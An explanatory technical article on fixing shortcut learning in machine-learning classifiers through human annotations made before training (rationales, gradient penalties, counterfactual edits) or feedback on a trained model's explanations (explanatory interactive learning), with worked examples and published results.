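# Correcting Machine Learning Models With Human Annotation Before or After Training

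## What does it mean to correct a model before or after training?

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into dogs and cats or emails into work and personal. Most classifiers are built through supervised training, in which people collect examples and label each one with the right answer. A training program runs the examples through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the labels using a formula called the loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and training usually takes many. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

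A label gives the answer but not the reason for it. If an irrelevant feature correlates with the label in the training data, a model can reduce the loss just as well by relying on that feature as by relying on what people care about. People can supply the missing reasons before training, by marking which words or parts of an image matter, or after training, by looking at what the model has learned and objecting to it.

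### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. Researchers also use "spurious correlation" or "confounder" to mean much the same thing. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can learn to rely on the water and then misclassify a landbird in front of a lake. That correlation exists in nature, but others come from how people assembled the dataset, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

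The consequences can be serious. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) cite a model that was meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients. It learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of readmission. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data were readmitted less often because they had received better care from the start.

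Models often learn a shortcut even when the data also contains the proper features. The usual explanation is that the shortcut is easier to learn or less noisy than those features.

### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 small greyscale images for training and 10,000 for testing. The task is to name the digit. Ross and colleagues turned it into a controlled test of shortcuts, Decoy MNIST, by adding 4×4-pixel grey swatches in randomly chosen corners of the images. In the training images the digit *y* determines the shade of the swatch:

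shade = 255 − 25*y*

In the training images, a 0 comes with a white swatch (255), a 3 with a light grey one (180) and a 7 with a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shades are random. A model could therefore classify every training image correctly from the swatch alone, but this would not help it classify the test images.

The network that Ross and colleagues trained was small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test. On Decoy MNIST it reached 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Note that the training figure went *up*. Anyone who looked only at that number would have picked the broken model as the better one. (Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had learned something about handwriting too.)

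The size of the drop depends on the network and the details of the decoys, so the 55% is best read as the result for one small network. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, used a simple convolutional network, a design suited to images, and saw test accuracy fall from 98.8% to 78.9%. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, put a swatch in all four corners and saw it fall from 98.7% to 72.5%.

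More recent networks have the same problem. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. They varied how reliably the shortcut matched the label. When the shortcut was more reliable, ResNet18, a widely used image network, was more accurate on test images with the same shortcut and less accurate on test images where the shortcut was random.

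### Marking the corners first

Someone who knows about the swatches can mark them as irrelevant before training starts. Ross and colleagues recorded such marks as a grid of zeros and ones, *A*, with a row for each image and a column for each pixel. A 1 at position *A*<sub>nd</sub> means that pixel *d* should not matter for the label of image *n*. Training then penalises the network for relying on the marked pixels, a technique known as explanation regularisation. With the swatches marked, test accuracy returned to the level the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

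Annotation before training records human knowledge beyond the label, and people provide it without seeing the model. They can mark the parts of an input that don't matter or the parts that do. A rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for a label. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives an example from a dataset of sentence pairs. One sentence describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, the other says the child has brown hair, and the label is "contradiction". The rationale is the words "blond" and "brown".

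The experimenters put the swatches in the corners of the Decoy MNIST images themselves, so they already knew which pixels to mark, and presumably nobody marked them by hand. Research on this subject relies heavily on simulated annotators, which are programs that supply stored correct annotations in place of a live person. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, point out that simulation is faster and cheaper but may not reflect what happens with real people, who make mistakes and get frustrated.

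Bekkemoen and Langseth object that if people know beforehand which features are irrelevant, they could just clean the data. That seems right for Decoy MNIST, where blacking out the four corners would be enough. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because human marks may be imprecise, and a penalty discourages the use of a wrongly marked feature without deleting it. Some shortcuts also can't be cut out. The colour tint Dembinsky and colleagues used covers the object as well as the background, so no mask removes it cleanly.

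### Looking at the model, then objecting

Now suppose nobody knew about the swatches. Researchers could discover them by examining what the trained network relies on. The usual tool is an attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of an input influenced the prediction. A simple kind, the input gradient, measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Another method, LIME, alters chunks of the input, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results.

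Ross and colleagues apply two explanation methods to an image of a 7 that their network misclassified as a 3. Both methods highlight the swatch in the corner of the image. A person who sees this can give feedback after training by objecting that the corner has nothing to do with the digit.

The attribution is needed because the network is right on 99.6% of its training images, so a person who checks only its answers will find almost nothing to correct. Ordinary active learning also doesn't show the person the model's reasons. Training goes in rounds, and the current model selects the examples that a person labels next, often those it is least certain about. In explanatory interactive learning, the person also sees the model's prediction and an explanation, and may correct either. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example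 of a husky that a model classifies as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. The person corrects the label and also marks the snow as irrelevant.

All of this depends on the attribution revealing the fault, which it doesn't always do. Friedrich and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, to their uncorrected Decoy MNIST network. In the example they show, the swatch isn't highlighted, even though the test accuracy leaves little doubt that the network relied on it.

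### Three things that "before or after" runs together

So far the two approaches look like opposites. In practice "before" and "after" can refer to any of these:

- when the person acts
- whether the person has seen the model
- whether the correction goes into a new training run or into a model that already exists

The three don't have to go together as they do in the simple stories above. Friedrich and colleagues work on explanatory interactive learning, but their standard experiments use stored masks from the start of training, before there is a trained model to look at. In a separate experiment, they trained a network on the decoys for 50 epochs before switching the masks on, and four of the six methods they tried restored test accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can recover from a shortcut it has already learned, which matters when retraining from scratch would cost too much.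 Because the masks were the same stored ones, the experiment doesn't show what people do when they see an explanation.

Bekkemoen and Langseth come closer to real feedback after training. Their procedure trains a model, shows its explanations to an annotator, and then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) with the annotator's marks. On Decoy MNIST, marks on 189 training images raised accuracy from 72.5% to 97%. But in their experiment with photographs of dogs and cats, a separate image-segmentation network produced the marks by outlining the animals. The marks were added after training, but they didn't depend on what the model had learned.

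People can also review a trained model and have their corrections applied in a new training run. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) in which crowdworkers looked at explanations from a trained text classifier and picked out words it should not have used. The researchers deleted those words from the data and trained the classifier again. In EluciDebug, an email sorter by Kulesza and colleagues, users instead changed the importance of individual words directly, without retraining.

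| Experiment | When the marks came | Did they draw on the model's explanations? | Where the correction went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, Decoy MNIST | Before training | No | New training run |
| Friedrich and colleagues, late switch-on | Before training, stored | No | Model already trained for 50 epochs |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth, dogs and cats | After training | No | Existing model |
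| Ribeiro and colleagues, text | After training | Yes | New training run on edited data |
| Kulesza and colleagues, email | After training | Yes | Existing model, no retraining |

Whether annotation comes before or after training also depends on which model is meant. Someone may inspect one model, mark its training images, and pass those images on to train a successor model, a later one whose training data people collected with the help of an earlier model. The marks then come after the first model's training and before the second's.

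### The trade-off

The main argument for annotating before training is that the annotations are attached to the data, so developers can reuse them when they replace the network. The drawback is that the annotator has to guess what will go wrong. Bekkemoen and Langseth argue that an annotator's knowledge is hard to write down without knowing what the model will learn, and that if the model doesn't need this knowledge, it can constrain training for no benefit.

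A toy experiment by Ross and colleagues shows how this could happen. They generated tiny coloured images in two classes, which a network could tell apart by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. Both rules worked perfectly, but the network learned the corner rule every time, whatever its random starting point. If an annotator had regarded the top-middle rule as a shortcut and marked those pixels as irrelevant, the marks would have guarded against a fault the trained network never had. The marks might still have been of some use, because in a further test, penalising the top-middle pixels helped the network reach a given accuracy with fewer examples.

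Dembinsky and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale. Masks of the relevant object brought no notable gain when the training data had no shortcut, and only small gains when the shortcut was weak.

Feedback after training avoids the guessing. Teso and colleagues argue that people then only need to correct faults the model actually shows, which they say dramatically reduces the annotation burden. They also note that most existing datasets lack marks on individual words or pixels, so somebody has to produce them if corrections are made before training. The argument is plausible, but it leaves out the work of training a model first and the time a person spends reading its explanations.

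Late feedback also covers only the faults that people can see at the time. When Friedrich and colleagues corrected a skin-cancer classifier that relied on coloured patches next to the lesions, its new explanations highlighted the dark corners of the images, a possible shortcut that nobody had marked. A second model trained on the same images might rely on the dark corners from the start, and feedback about the patches would not correct that. Bekkemoen and Langseth describe their feedback as "model specific" and consider this an advantage because it targets what this model got wrong, but it may be a disadvantage for anyone who expects to replace the model soon.

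Decoy MNIST can't show whether the timing of a correction matters, because the swatches are its only planted fault. The correct mask covers the same pixels whether a person draws it before or after training, and whichever network it is for.

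## How do annotations made before training shape a model?

For a model to learn from annotations, developers must put them in a form the training program can use, such as extra training examples or an extra term in the loss. Developers can also ask people to rewrite examples instead of marking them, changing only the relevant parts.

### Contrast examples

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted a classifier to learn more from each film review than whether it was positive or negative. One of them read 1,800 reviews and highlighted an average of eight or nine phrases in each that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film.

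Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which here amounts to a list of weights, one for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. To score a review, it adds up the weights of the words that appear in it, and a total above zero means "positive". Training looks for weights that put each review on the correct side of zero with some margin to spare. The highlighted phrases enter training in four steps:

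1. Take a positive review *x* and delete one highlighted phrase, such as "the romance was enchanting". The shortened review is a contrast example, *v*.
2. Require the score of *x* to be higher than the score of *v* by at least a margin *μ*. The shortened review may still count as positive, but less clearly so. (For a negative review the signs are reversed.)
3. Write both reviews as lists of numbers, subtract one from the other and divide by the margin: (*x* − *v*)/*μ*. The result is a pseudoexample with the same label as *x*.
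4. Add the pseudoexamples to the training set, with an adjustable importance, and train as usual.

Words that appear in both versions cancel out in the subtraction, so a pseudoexample contains only words from the deleted phrase. In effect, the classifier trains on thousands of tiny extra documents, each made from one highlighted phrase. The procedure does not directly lower the weights of words that nobody highlighted.

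The highlighted phrases raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% with 1,600 training reviews. Highlighting only half of the reviews achieved most of that gain, reaching 91.7%. But a classifier trained on the phrases alone did worse than one trained on reviews with the phrases cut out, and both did worse than ordinary training.

### A penalty on the gradient

The method works neatly because a linear classifier has one weight per word. In a neural network the influence of a word or pixel depends on the rest of the input, so there is no single number to push up or down. The closest equivalent is the input gradient, which Ross and colleagues put into the loss:

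*L*(*θ*, *X*, *y*, *A*) = Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> −*y*<sub>nk</sub> log(*ŷ*<sub>nk</sub>) + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> ( *A*<sub>nd</sub> · ∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log(*ŷ*<sub>nk</sub>) )² + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *θ*<sub>i</sub>²

- *n* counts the training examples, *k* the classes and *d* the features (for an image, the pixels).
- *X* is the set of training inputs, and *x*<sub>nd</sub> is the value of feature *d* in example *n*.
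- *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if *k* is the correct class for example *n*, and 0 otherwise.
- *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the probability that the network gives to class *k*.
- *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the annotator marked feature *d* as irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise.
- *θ*<sub>i</sub> are the network's parameters.
- *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> set how much the second and third terms count.

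The first term is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct class. The third is a standard penalty on large parameters. The second term, which is new, squares the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each marked feature and adds the result to the loss. Examples without marks contribute nothing to this term, so annotators don't have to cover the whole dataset.

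Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero. They point out that nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and that in many models it should be small when the input is far from the decision boundary.

### A worked example

The smallest useful case is a logistic classifier with two features. It computes the score *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and turns it into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) that the label is 1. This example compares two possible sets of weights on the input (1, 1), whose correct label is 1.

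| | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of label 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Gradient for feature 2 | −1.81 | 0 |
| Squared gradient | 3.28 | 0 |

The two classifiers fit the label equally well. Suppose an annotator has marked feature 2 as irrelevant. With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), and its derivative with respect to *x*<sub>2</sub> is *w*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*p*). For the first classifier, that is 2 × (1 − 1.905) ≈ −1.81, or about 3.28 when squared. For the second, it is zero because *w*<sub>2</sub> is zero, so training now favours the second classifier, which ignores feature 2.

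Without the mark, training would slightly favour the first classifier, which relies on both features. The ordinary penalty on large parameters adds up the squared weights, which gives 5 for the first classifier and 9 for the second. At the *λ*<sub>2</sub> of 0.0001 that Ross and colleagues used, the difference is only 0.0004, and a *λ*<sub>1</sub> of 0.001 would be enough to outweigh it.

*λ*<sub>1</sub> is hard to choose for a real network. Developers normally keep the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this favours a setting that leaves the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the cross-entropy and the gradient term are about the same size. This meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments, and a value ten times larger or smaller made little difference. If *λ*<sub>1</sub> is far too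 high, the labels have little effect on training and the network ends up guessing.

### What the penalty achieved

This penalty brought test accuracy on Decoy MNIST back to normal. Ross and colleagues got a similar result with tables of numbers. They joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated data on breast tumours, so that either half could predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After they marked those measurements as irrelevant, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

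The toy task with tiny coloured images, where the network always settled on the corner rule, better shows how many annotations the method needs. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network switch to the top-middle rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. With fewer annotations or a weaker penalty, the network could use a mixture of both rules.

Fifty annotated images were enough if every minibatch, the group of examples (here 256) used for a single adjustment of the parameters, included annotated ones. If 50 of roughly 20,000 images are annotated, a random minibatch contains fewer than one of them on average, and many adjustments don't use the annotations at all. So the number of annotations needed depends partly on how the training program distributes them across minibatches.

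Marks can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. When they penalised the corners instead, accuracy was lower than without marks until the training set was large enough. They suggest that the top-middle rule may be harder to learn, since three different colours can be arranged in 24 ways and four matching corners in only four. If so, forbidding an easy feature can lower accuracy when training data is limited, even if the annotator is right to forbid it.

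### When nobody knows what to mark

Ross and colleagues also offer a method for cases with no annotations, called "find-another-explanation". They train a network without marks and look at its gradients on the training data. A program then marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, typically those whose gradients are at least two thirds as large as the largest one. They train a second network with these marks, so that it has to rely on other features. They repeat the process, adding new marks to the old ones, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert can then inspect the networks and choose the one that uses sensible features.

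In the toy colour task, the first network used the corner rule, the second used the top-middle rule, and the third could only guess because the data contains no other rule. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the swatches.

No expert took part in these experiments, so the results show that the candidates included a good network but not whether a person would have picked it. The method also falls between annotating first and correcting later, since a program makes the marks and the person acts only once there are trained models to compare.

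### The general form

Many later methods replace the gradient or the squared penalty with something else. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, write the general explanation-regularisation loss as

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + *λ*<sub>ER</sub> · *Φ*(*r̂*, *ṙ*)

where *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary loss, *r̂* is the model's attribution for each word, *ṙ* is the human annotation, *Φ* measures how far apart the two are and *λ*<sub>ER</sub> sets how much the disagreement counts. Developers have to choose each of these parts:

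- **The attribution.** It can come from gradients, from a separate model trained to produce explanations, or from attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much each word draws on the others.
- **The measure of disagreement.** A squared difference pushes the scores of marked words up towards one and those of unmarked words down towards zero. A gentler option only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones, which makes sense if the marks are noisy.
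- **The annotation.** People can mark each example separately, or write one list of important words that a program applies to every example. The list is cheaper but can't take context into account.

The gradient penalty is close to a special case in which the annotator marks only irrelevant features and the target for those features is zero.

### Rewriting the examples

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to edit film reviews instead of marking them. Workers had to turn a negative review into a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review of a sports film, a worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The training set then contained both versions, each with its own label.

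Pairing each review with its edited version removes shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so a classifier learns to use genre as evidence of sentiment. Editors who reverse a review's sentiment have no reason to change its genre, so "horror" appears in both the negative and positive versions and no longer predicts sentiment.

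A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews got 79.3% of original test reviews right but only 55.7% of edited ones. When trained on both originals and edits, it got about 82% of the original test reviews and 92% of the edited ones right. Adding the edits doubled the amount of training data, so it is fairer to compare this with training on the same total number of unedited reviews. In that comparison, BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, was slightly less accurate on original reviews when trained with the edits (88.5% against 90.2%) but more accurate on Amazon product reviews (85.1% against 80.0%). The Amazon reviews measure out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that differs systematically from the training data. Most of the other models Kaushik and colleagues tried also did better on out-of-distribution data, though one did slightly worse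 on the Amazon reviews.

The results are worse for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one model on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them edited versions of the rest, and another on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained on the edited data did no better on sentences from other sources and did worse on a test with misleading negation words. Because editors change as little as possible, the edited data was also repetitive, with only about 70% as many distinct word sequences as the ordinary data.

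*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives a more precise explanation. Suppose one sentence says that a lady's two children are eating pizza, and a second says that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the second contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children is just as relevant, but it stays the same in both versions, so the model learns to ignore numbers. It may then fail on a pair in which "two" becomes "three".

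They work this out for a simple linear model with two kinds of features. Valid features have the same relation to the label at test time as in training, but the relation between shortcut features and the label can change. Each feature has an average of +*μ* for one label and −*μ* for the other. A perfect edit shifts every valid feature by 2*μ*, which moves its average to that of the opposite label, and leaves the shortcuts unchanged. After training on originals and perfect edits, the model gives the shortcuts a weight of zero.

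If the editors change only some of the valid features, the model can't distinguish the rest from shortcuts. Joshi and He assume that every feature has the same variance and that the shortcut signal is as strong as the valid one. Edited data then gives a worse model than unedited data unless the edited features carry at least (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the valid signal (measured by the squared length of its mean). The exact figure is specific to this toy model, but the threshold is surprisingly high.

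Their experiments with real sentences fit this account. Edited data improved out-of-distribution accuracy only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, the edited data lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits also strengthened one shortcut, because sentences containing words such as "not" were more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the original.

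### When marks carry usable information

The effect of marking words also differs between tasks. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) found that scrambling words inside the marked evidence lowered accuracy, while scrambling the other words often raised out-of-distribution accuracy. This led Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues to test, in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), whether marks help on unfamiliar data even if they do little on familiar data.

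They used two training methods. In "classify and extract", the model learns to predict the label and the human marks at the same time. In "extract, then classify", one model selects the important words and another predicts the label from those words alone. The results below are for ELECTRA, a pretrained language model similar to BERT.

| Task and test data | Labels only | Classify and extract | Extract, then classify |
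|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, same source (accuracy) | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews (accuracy) | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Inference, same source (F1 score) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference, other sources (F1 score) | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The marks made no real difference to sentiment classification on reviews from the same source as the training data, but they made a large difference on reviews from other sources. Zaidan's method showed the same pattern, and raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 55.7% to 74.8%. Marking a quarter of the training reviews usually worked about as well as marking all of them. On natural language inference, the marks didn't help ELECTRA at all.

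Katakkar and colleagues found that annotators had marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the inference data. A word like "amazing" suggests a positive review almost anywhere, so a model can apply what it learns from that mark to other reviews. Inference depends on the relation between two sentences, and the same word can support "follows" in one pair and "contradicts" in another. If annotators mark nearly every word at some point, the marks give little information about which words matter in general.

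This explanation seems right to me, but the evidence is limited because it comes from two datasets that also differ in length and vocabulary.

The marks in inference data are quite selective within a single example. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, count about 6 marked words in an average text of 23 or 24. The marks stop being selective only when added up over the whole dataset. Katakkar and colleagues also acknowledge conflicting evidence from Stacey and colleagues, who trained a model's attention on human marks and found gains on inference.

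To measure how much human marks can help a model, Carton and colleagues took a BERT model trained on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and deleted everything from the test passages except the sentences people had marked as necessary. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the marks did help the model avoid distracting text.

They then deliberately introduced errors into the marks. Dropping about 40% of the marked words eliminated the advantage, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On their other two datasets, one of them an inference dataset, the marks helped only when they were more than 90% complete. Some marks were also misleading. The model answered 26% of the questions incorrectly when it saw only the marked text, and it would have answered about a quarter of those, or roughly 7% of all questions, correctly with the full passage.

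These benefits were harder to achieve through training. Standard training on the marks gave 67.0% accuracy on MultiRC, slightly below plain BERT's 68.1%. Carton and colleagues reached 71.2% by penalising missed words more heavily than extra ones, selecting whole sentences, and tagging the important words without hiding the others. The same approach raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.5% on a fact-checking dataset, and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points on the inference dataset. These results are for the best of many variants (72 for MultiRC), so the true gains are probably a little smaller.

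It would be useful to know in advance which marks will help. Carton and colleagues tried training only on marks that led the model to the right answer, but this made no difference or lowered accuracy. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested a related idea on six datasets and four models. How well a model predicted from the marked words alone didn't indicate whether training on them would help. Training attention on the marks improved average results in only about half of the comparisons. The clearest gain was a 14% rise in BERT's score for recognising arguments on new topics, a task on which the other three models gained nothing.

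Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining marks from several annotators of hate speech. Keeping every word that anyone had marked usually worked better than keeping only the words everyone had marked. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words do more damage than extra ones. Disagreement among annotators is still a limit, since even strong models can't match inconsistent marks (*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, 2026).

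### Does the annotator have to predict the fault?

The central weakness of annotating before training is still that people have to guess which irrelevant features a model might use, and an ordinary dataset contains many. The usual reply is that people can mark what *is* relevant, which requires knowing the task but not predicting what the model will do. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators didn't need to know which features the classifier used, and Kaushik and colleagues' editors broke the link between "horror" and bad reviews without knowing that it existed. Joshi and He see this as the main difference between edited data and most other methods for removing shortcuts, which generally require some prior knowledge of the shortcuts.

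This is a good reply for sentiment, but in general it requires complete annotations instead of a forecast. How serious that is depends on how a method treats the unmarked parts. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they didn't have to mark everything, and their method can tolerate missing marks because it only adds evidence about the highlighted phrases. When developers train attention to match the marks, every unmarked word gets a target of zero, so the model is trained to ignore any relevant word the annotator overlooked. Edited data has the same problem with any valid feature the editors leave unchanged.

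Marking relevant features also doesn't help when the shortcut is one of them. The word "not" may be why two sentences contradict each other, so an annotator would be right to mark it, but a model that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction has still learned a shortcut. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that a highlight shows only that a word is important, not how it leads to the label or in which other sentences it would mean something different.

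## How does feedback on a trained model's explanations change it?

A person's objection to a trained model's explanation changes the model only if developers turn it into something that alters the parameters, such as new training examples, a penalty, different weights for the existing examples or a direct edit to the network.

### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning together with an algorithm for it called CAIPI. (The explanations come from LIME, and caipirinhas are made with limes.) CAIPI starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It trains a first model on the labelled examples and then repeats these steps:

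1. Select an example from the pool, usually one the model is uncertain about.
2. Predict its label with the current model.
3. Explain the prediction by listing the few words or image parts that contributed most to it.
4. Show the example, the prediction and the explanation to a person, who corrects them where necessary.
5. Add the example and the corrections to the training set, and train the model again.

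The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the model is good enough. What the person does in step 4 depends on which of three cases comes up:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The prediction and the explanation are both correct, so there is nothing to do.
- **Wrong.** The person gives the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. The explanation must be wrong too, but CAIPI doesn't ask anyone to correct it.
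- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The person points out the parts that the explanation lists as relevant but that have nothing to do with the label.

Ordinary active learning cannot handle right answers given for the wrong reasons, which would be by far the most common fault on Decoy MNIST.

The first few rounds can be confusing, because a model that has seen very little data may give arbitrarily bad explanations. Teso and Kersting suggest leaving the explanations out until the model has had some training.

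### From an objection to new examples

CAIPI turns each objection into counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label and the irrelevant part changed. For every part the person rejects, a program makes *c* copies. It can fill that part with a random value, a chosen alternative or the value from another example of the same class. If someone rejects three words and *c* is 5, the training set grows by 15 examples. (Borrowing a value from the same class wouldn't help with a perfect shortcut, since every example of that class would have the same value.)

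The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows why this works. Its input was (1, 1), the correct label was 1, and the weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) fitted equally well. Suppose a person sees that the classifier with weights (1, 2) relies on feature 2, and the person marks that feature as irrelevant. The program then adds two counterexamples, (1, 0) and (1, −1), both with the label 1.

| Example | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (3, 0) |
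|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0), counterexample | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −1), counterexample | −1 | 3 |
| Total cross-entropy | 1.68 | 0.15 |

A negative score means label 0, so the first classifier now gets an example wrong. The second gives all three examples the same score because it ignores feature 2. Ordinary training on these examples therefore favours the second classifier, without adding a term to the loss or choosing *λ*<sub>1</sub>.

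The two counterexamples differ only in feature 2, so a linear classifier gives them exactly the same score only if its weight on that feature is zero. The gradient penalty also moves this weight toward zero. Training on the counterexamples encourages a zero weight but doesn't guarantee it. Weights of (3, 1), for example, would give scores of 4, 3 and 2, which are all on the correct side, although the classifier still relies a little on feature 2.

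Counterexamples work with any kind of model, including ones that have no gradients to penalise. The price is a larger training set.

### Simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added the same kind of swatches to the pictures as in Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, a small network classified 48% of the test images correctly. With one counterexample for each training image, it classified 82% correctly, and with three or five, about 85%, roughly the same as with the gradient penalty.

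These are large gains, but the experiment left out most of the feedback loop. The program made counterexamples for every training image, so nobody selected examples, looked at explanations or objected to anything. Adding five counterexamples per image also made the training set six times as large.

Two other experiments ran the whole loop with a simulated annotator. One used the task with tiny coloured images, in which either the corner rule or the top-middle rule gives the right answer. A linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features hardly responded to the counterexamples and went on using both rules. A similar classifier that prefers to use few features responded clearly. Left alone, it leaned towards the top-middle rule, but corrections moved it to the corner rule. (The neural network of Ross and colleagues always chose the corner rule on this task, so the correction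 a person needs to make can depend on the type of model.)

In the other experiment, a model sorted posts from Christian and atheist discussion groups. With corrections, its explanations came steadily closer to a list of relevant words. But a feature-selection program had made that list by choosing about a fifth of the vocabulary, so a person might not have objected to the same words.

In all of these experiments, the simulated annotator found every part that the explanation had wrongly listed as relevant. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or mistaken, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in that case. Their only study with people was a questionnaire about trust, which didn't collect corrections.

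### A biologist corrects a plant-disease classifier

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied explanatory interactive learning to a real scientific problem. They trained networks to distinguish healthy from fungus-infected sugar beet leaves, using images of small discs cut from the leaves. One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some outside the visible range.

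The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves). This was suspiciously good, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM showed that the network recognised infected samples mainly by the agar, the nutrient gel under the discs. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves, but the network couldn't use that difference in a field, where there is no agar under the leaves.

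A plant physiologist reviewed the predictions and explanations and decided that the background is never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers then marked everything outside the leaf in each image as irrelevant. They retrained the network from the same starting values, applying the gradient penalty to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

| Hyperspectral network, balanced accuracy | Before correction | After correction |
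|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The original test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a successful correction should lower the score on them. The corrected network did better than the uncorrected one when the background no longer revealed the answer. The uncorrected network's score of 50% in the last row is no better than chance.

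On the colour images, Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 but couldn't completely stop the network from using the background. The correction probably worked better on the hyperspectral images because the corrected network relied mainly on wavelengths that the colour images don't contain. Feedback can reduce a model's use of a feature, but it can't add a better one to the data.

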